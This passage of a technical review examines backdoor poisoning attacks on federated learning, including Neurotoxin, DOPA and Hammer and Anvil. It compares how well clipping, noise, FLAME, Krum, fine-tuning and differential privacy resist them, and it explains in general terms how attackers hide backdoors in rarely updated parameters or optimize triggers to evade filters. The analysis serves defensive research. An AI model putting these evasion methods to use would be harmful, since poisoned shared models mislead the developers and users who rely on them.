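where ρ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of that layer's inputs. If small input changes fool a model, as they do for most image classifiers, a small weight change may be enough to plant a backdoor. However, the proof needs a layer at least as wide as the number of data points, which is rarely true of large datasets. It also shows only that such a change exists, and training might not find it.

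The introduction to *Attack of the Tails* lists differential privacy among the defenses that the attacks survive. The paper's own noise experiment supports a weaker claim, because adding noise to the averaged model did defend against the backdoor. However, as the noise increased, accuracy fell on the test set as a whole and on ordinary airplanes, and it fell further on correctly labeled Southwest planes. DP-SGD has the same unequal effect on small groups. A server that chose its noise level by watching overall accuracy would underestimate the harm to unusual inputs, which this attacker targets.

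### Backdoors in parameters that honest clients rarely change

A backdoor usually fades after the attacker leaves because honest clients keep updating the same parameters. In *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022), the attacker avoids the parameters that honest clients change most and stores the backdoor in the others. The paper measures a backdoor's lifespan as the number of rounds from the end of the attack until the backdoor's success rate drops below 50%.

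Their main task was next-word prediction on Reddit comments, with 10 of 8,000 devices taking part in each round. One malicious device took part in each of 40 rounds. In every experiment, the server clipped updates to the tightest bound that did not hurt ordinary training. They then repeated one test with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.001.

| Attack | Lifespan with clipping | Lifespan with clipping and noise |
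|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backdoor | 17 rounds | 13 rounds |
| Neurotoxin | 70 rounds | 41 rounds |

The noise shortened Neurotoxin's lifespan by about 40% and the ordinary backdoor's by about a quarter. Zhang and colleagues explain that honest updates already disturb the parameters an ordinary backdoor uses, so a little extra noise changes less there than in the parameters Neurotoxin uses, where the server's noise is the main disturbance. Neurotoxin with noise still lasted more than twice as long as the ordinary backdoor without it.

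Noise this small erodes a backdoor slowly. Much of it cancels from round to round, so 41 rounds of noise at 0.001 move a typical parameter by only about 0.006. Honest updates erase an ordinary backdoor faster because they keep pushing parameters in consistent directions. Much of the apparent protection from noise that preserves accuracy therefore came from honest training, and both attacks are designed to keep honest updates from erasing the backdoor.

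Neurotoxin kept its advantage when each round had 100 devices, one of them malicious for 150 rounds. Its lifespan was 154 rounds, compared with 56 for the ordinary backdoor. Only one in every 2,000 updates came from a malicious device. Both lifespans are short compared with the 2,200 rounds of the longest runs, so the backdoor would matter most if the attack came shortly before the developer released the model. Zhang and colleagues say they used much less noise than DP-SGD normally adds. They do not expect Neurotoxin to work where an ordinary attack cannot plant a backdoor at all, for example because the server adds a lot of noise.

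### A single client against clipping and noise

*DOPA* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the attacker one client out of 100 and no knowledge of the server's defense. The server chooses 10 clients per round and the attack lasts 50 rounds, so the attacker takes part about five times on average. The attacker designs a trigger that works on several simulated versions of how honest clients might train the model, instead of using a fixed mark.

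The table gives attack success on CIFAR-10, averaged over the ten rounds after the attack. Clients held moderately different mixes of images. A3FL is an earlier attack that also designs its trigger. The noise figure is a standard deviation.

| Defense | Neurotoxin, 10 malicious clients | A3FL, 1 malicious client | DOPA, 1 malicious client |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.50% | 99.20% | 100% |
| Clipping at 1.0 | 3.35% | 99.24% | 100% |
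| Clipping at 1.0, noise 0.0015 | 1.67% | 97.46% | 100% |
| Clipping at 0.1 | 0.53% | 23.69% | 90.64% |
| FLAME (filtering, clipping and noise) | 0.48% | 8.13% | 99.12% |
| Krum (keeps the most typical update) | 0.56% | 11.18% | 42.75% |

Adding noise to clipping made almost no difference to A3FL or DOPA, the two attacks with designed triggers. Tightening the clipping bound from 1.0 to 0.1 weakened A3FL far more than adding noise did. When clients held very different mixes of photographs, A3FL succeeded only 17% of the time even without a defense, while DOPA still succeeded 100% of the time against clipping with noise.

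The noise was too small to have much effect. With a clipping bound of 1.0 and ten equally weighted clients, one client can move the average by 0.1, which is 67 times the noise's standard deviation in any one direction. Over the 50 rounds, five such pushes in the same direction add up to 0.5, while the noise in that direction grows to only about 0.011. A ResNet18 has about 11 million parameters, so if the server adds the noise to the average, the noise's total length in one round is about 5, fifty times the attacker's maximum push. But the noise is spread evenly over millions of directions, so very little of it opposes the backdoor.

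DOPA succeeds partly because its trigger can work on a model that has not been poisoned. When Qin and colleagues applied a finished trigger to a model that had never received a malicious update, it produced the attacker's label 50.38% of the time. In some runs Krum rejected every malicious update, and the trigger still worked 40% to 50% of the time. Poisoning accounts for the rest, raising the rate from about half to 100%. On TinyImageNet, a harder set of photographs, the trigger did not work without poisoning. There, FLAME held DOPA's success rate to 1.69%, while clipping with noise left it at 91.31%.

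The backdoor's success rate stayed close to 100% for 2,000 rounds under several defenses, although the attack took place only in the first 50. In a separate test with a deliberately less refined trigger, the server added noise after the attack had ended. How long the backdoor lasted depended on how many simulated versions the attacker had used, and with only two it faded early. Small noise can therefore wear down a poorly designed trigger.

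The attack's effect on clean accuracy is less certain. Under clipping with noise, average accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 3.48 points lower with the attack than without it, the largest drop under any defense. On TinyImageNet it was 1.03 points higher, and all the runs used one random seed, so the CIFAR-10 drop may be chance. Qin and colleagues compare accuracy with and without the attack under the same defense, so their results don't show how much the noise itself reduced accuracy.

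Earlier defenses may have looked stronger than they were because their tests used easier triggers. Abad and colleagues found that most evaluations of backdoor defenses use simple, visible patches. Naseri and colleagues used one such patch, a white pixel, and a defense tuned against it might not stop a trigger the attacker has optimized.

### Filtering updates before adding noise

FLAME compensates for the weakness of small noise by first removing suspicious updates. The server groups updates by direction and discards those outside the main group. It then clips the remaining updates to the median length and adds noise. A malicious update that passes the filter must point in roughly the same direction as the honest ones, and clipping limits its length, so less noise should be enough to counter it.

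FLAME worked against some attacks. In the table above, it reduced A3FL's success rate from 99.20% to 8.13%, while clipping at 1.0 with noise had almost no effect. In Li and colleagues' tests with client-side noise, it also removed most attackers who skipped the noise. But DOPA's single client got past FLAME on CIFAR-10. When Qin and colleagues changed the network to VGG16, an older and larger design, DOPA and A3FL both succeeded more than 99% of the time against FLAME.

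The noise in these tests was again small. Qin and colleagues set FLAME's noise factor to 0.001. If that factor multiplies the clipping bound, one of ten clients can move the average by about 100 times the noise. In that case, FLAME's protection must have come mostly from its filter and clipping.

FLAME also gives no ordinary client-level privacy guarantee, even with more noise. The usual proof assumes that removing one client changes the sum of the updates by at most the clipping bound. In FLAME, removing one client can also change which other updates the filter accepts and the median length that the server uses as the clipping bound. A proof would have to account for both effects.

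### Which combinations resist an attacker who knows everything

In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested defenses against a much stronger attacker, who knows the server's algorithm and settings and sees every honest update before sending their own. Real attackers would rarely have that much information, but a defense that stops this one should also stop weaker ones.

Fenaux and colleagues classify attacks by how far the malicious updates lie from the honest average. Filters and clipping work against updates far from that average. Fine-tuning the shared model afterwards on a small clean dataset works against updates close to it, because these leave only a weak backdoor. Each method alone leaves a range of distances that the attacker can use. FLAME combines three methods, but all of them limit large or unusual updates, so Fenaux and colleagues argue that it remains open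 to subtle updates from many clients.

They trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients and adapted the attack to each defense. For fine-tuning, the server had 2,000 clean images, 4% of the training set. They counted a defense as broken when attack success exceeded about 50%. For the defenses they could not break, the table shows the strongest attack they tried, with eight malicious clients.

| Defense | Malicious clients (of 20) | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
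|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 99.62% | 83.02% |
| Norm bounding | 1 | 90.49% | 87.93% |
| Fine-tuning alone | 1 | 87.47% | 79.01% |
| FLAME | 2 | 55.61% | 82.16% |
| FLAME | 8 | 98.25% | 80.06% |
| Norm bounding + fine-tuning | 4 | 67.86% | 83.50% |
| Krum + fine-tuning | 8 | 26.87% | 76.03% |
| FLAME + fine-tuning | 8 | 13.66% | 74.86% |

Fenaux and colleagues report that one malicious client broke norm bounding at every bound that still allowed the model to learn. FLAME was somewhat stronger. Breaking it took two attackers when clients held similar photographs, four when they held different mixes, and eight on MNIST.

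Fine-tuning made the largest difference. With eight attackers, adding it to FLAME cut attack success from 98.25% to 13.66% but lowered clean accuracy by about five points. The attack also did not break Krum with fine-tuning, which adds no noise. The experiment includes noise only as part of FLAME, so it does not show whether noise helped when combined with fine-tuning.

Fenaux and colleagues call their three best combinations "undefeated", which may overstate the results. The backdoor still worked 35.51% of the time against the third, which pairs a filter called Multi-Metrics with fine-tuning, while guessing among ten classes would give 10%. They also appear to have reused attacks optimized against the filter alone, arguing that an attack optimal against the filter is also optimal against the combination. That argument depends on a simplified theory in which only the distance from the honest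 updates matters. An attacker who trained the backdoor specifically to survive fine-tuning might do better.

Norm bounding has one practical advantage over FLAME because it can work with secure aggregation. Fenaux and colleagues describe norm bounds as efficient to enforce with cryptographic proofs, which were still a research problem in 2019.

### Noise strong enough to give privacy

The defenses that failed above used weak differential privacy. The DOPA test used a noise multiplier of about 0.015, which gives an ε above 2,000 for each round in which a client takes part. Naseri and colleagues tested central differential privacy at ε = 3 with a multiplier of 2.5, more than 160 times as large.

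At that level, the guarantee limits a single malicious client. The earlier estimate for DP-SGD certificates also applies here, with a shift of μ = √r/σ standard deviations for a client that takes part in r rounds at noise multiplier σ. The table gives the resulting upper bound on average attack success for a trigger that works 1% of the time without poisoning.

| Noise multiplier | Rounds with the malicious client | Highest possible average attack success |
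|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 5 | No useful limit |
| 1 | 5 | 46% |
| 2.5 | 5 | 8% |
| 2.5 | 40 | 58% |
| 7 | 40 | 8% |

The bound does not depend on which inputs the attacker targets or which parameters hold the backdoor, so edge-case attacks and Neurotoxin do not get around it. Later training rounds cannot raise it either. A trigger like DOPA's can still benefit from a high starting success rate. If it already works half the time on a clean model, the limit for five rounds at a noise multiplier of 2.5 is 81%. Cooperating clients also weaken the bound quickly, with five of them in the same five rounds raising the limit from 8% to 98%.

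None of the four attack papers tested noise this strong, and their simulated federations were too small for such a test to be useful. With ten clients per round and a clipping bound of 1.0, a multiplier of 2.5 adds noise of 0.25 to every parameter, which would probably ruin the model. With 6,500 clients per round, as in Gboard, the same multiplier adds noise of only about 0.0004, less than in the DOPA test. The most one client can contribute to the averaged update also shrinks, to about 0.00015. A fair test of these attacks against differential privacy would need rounds with thousands of clients.
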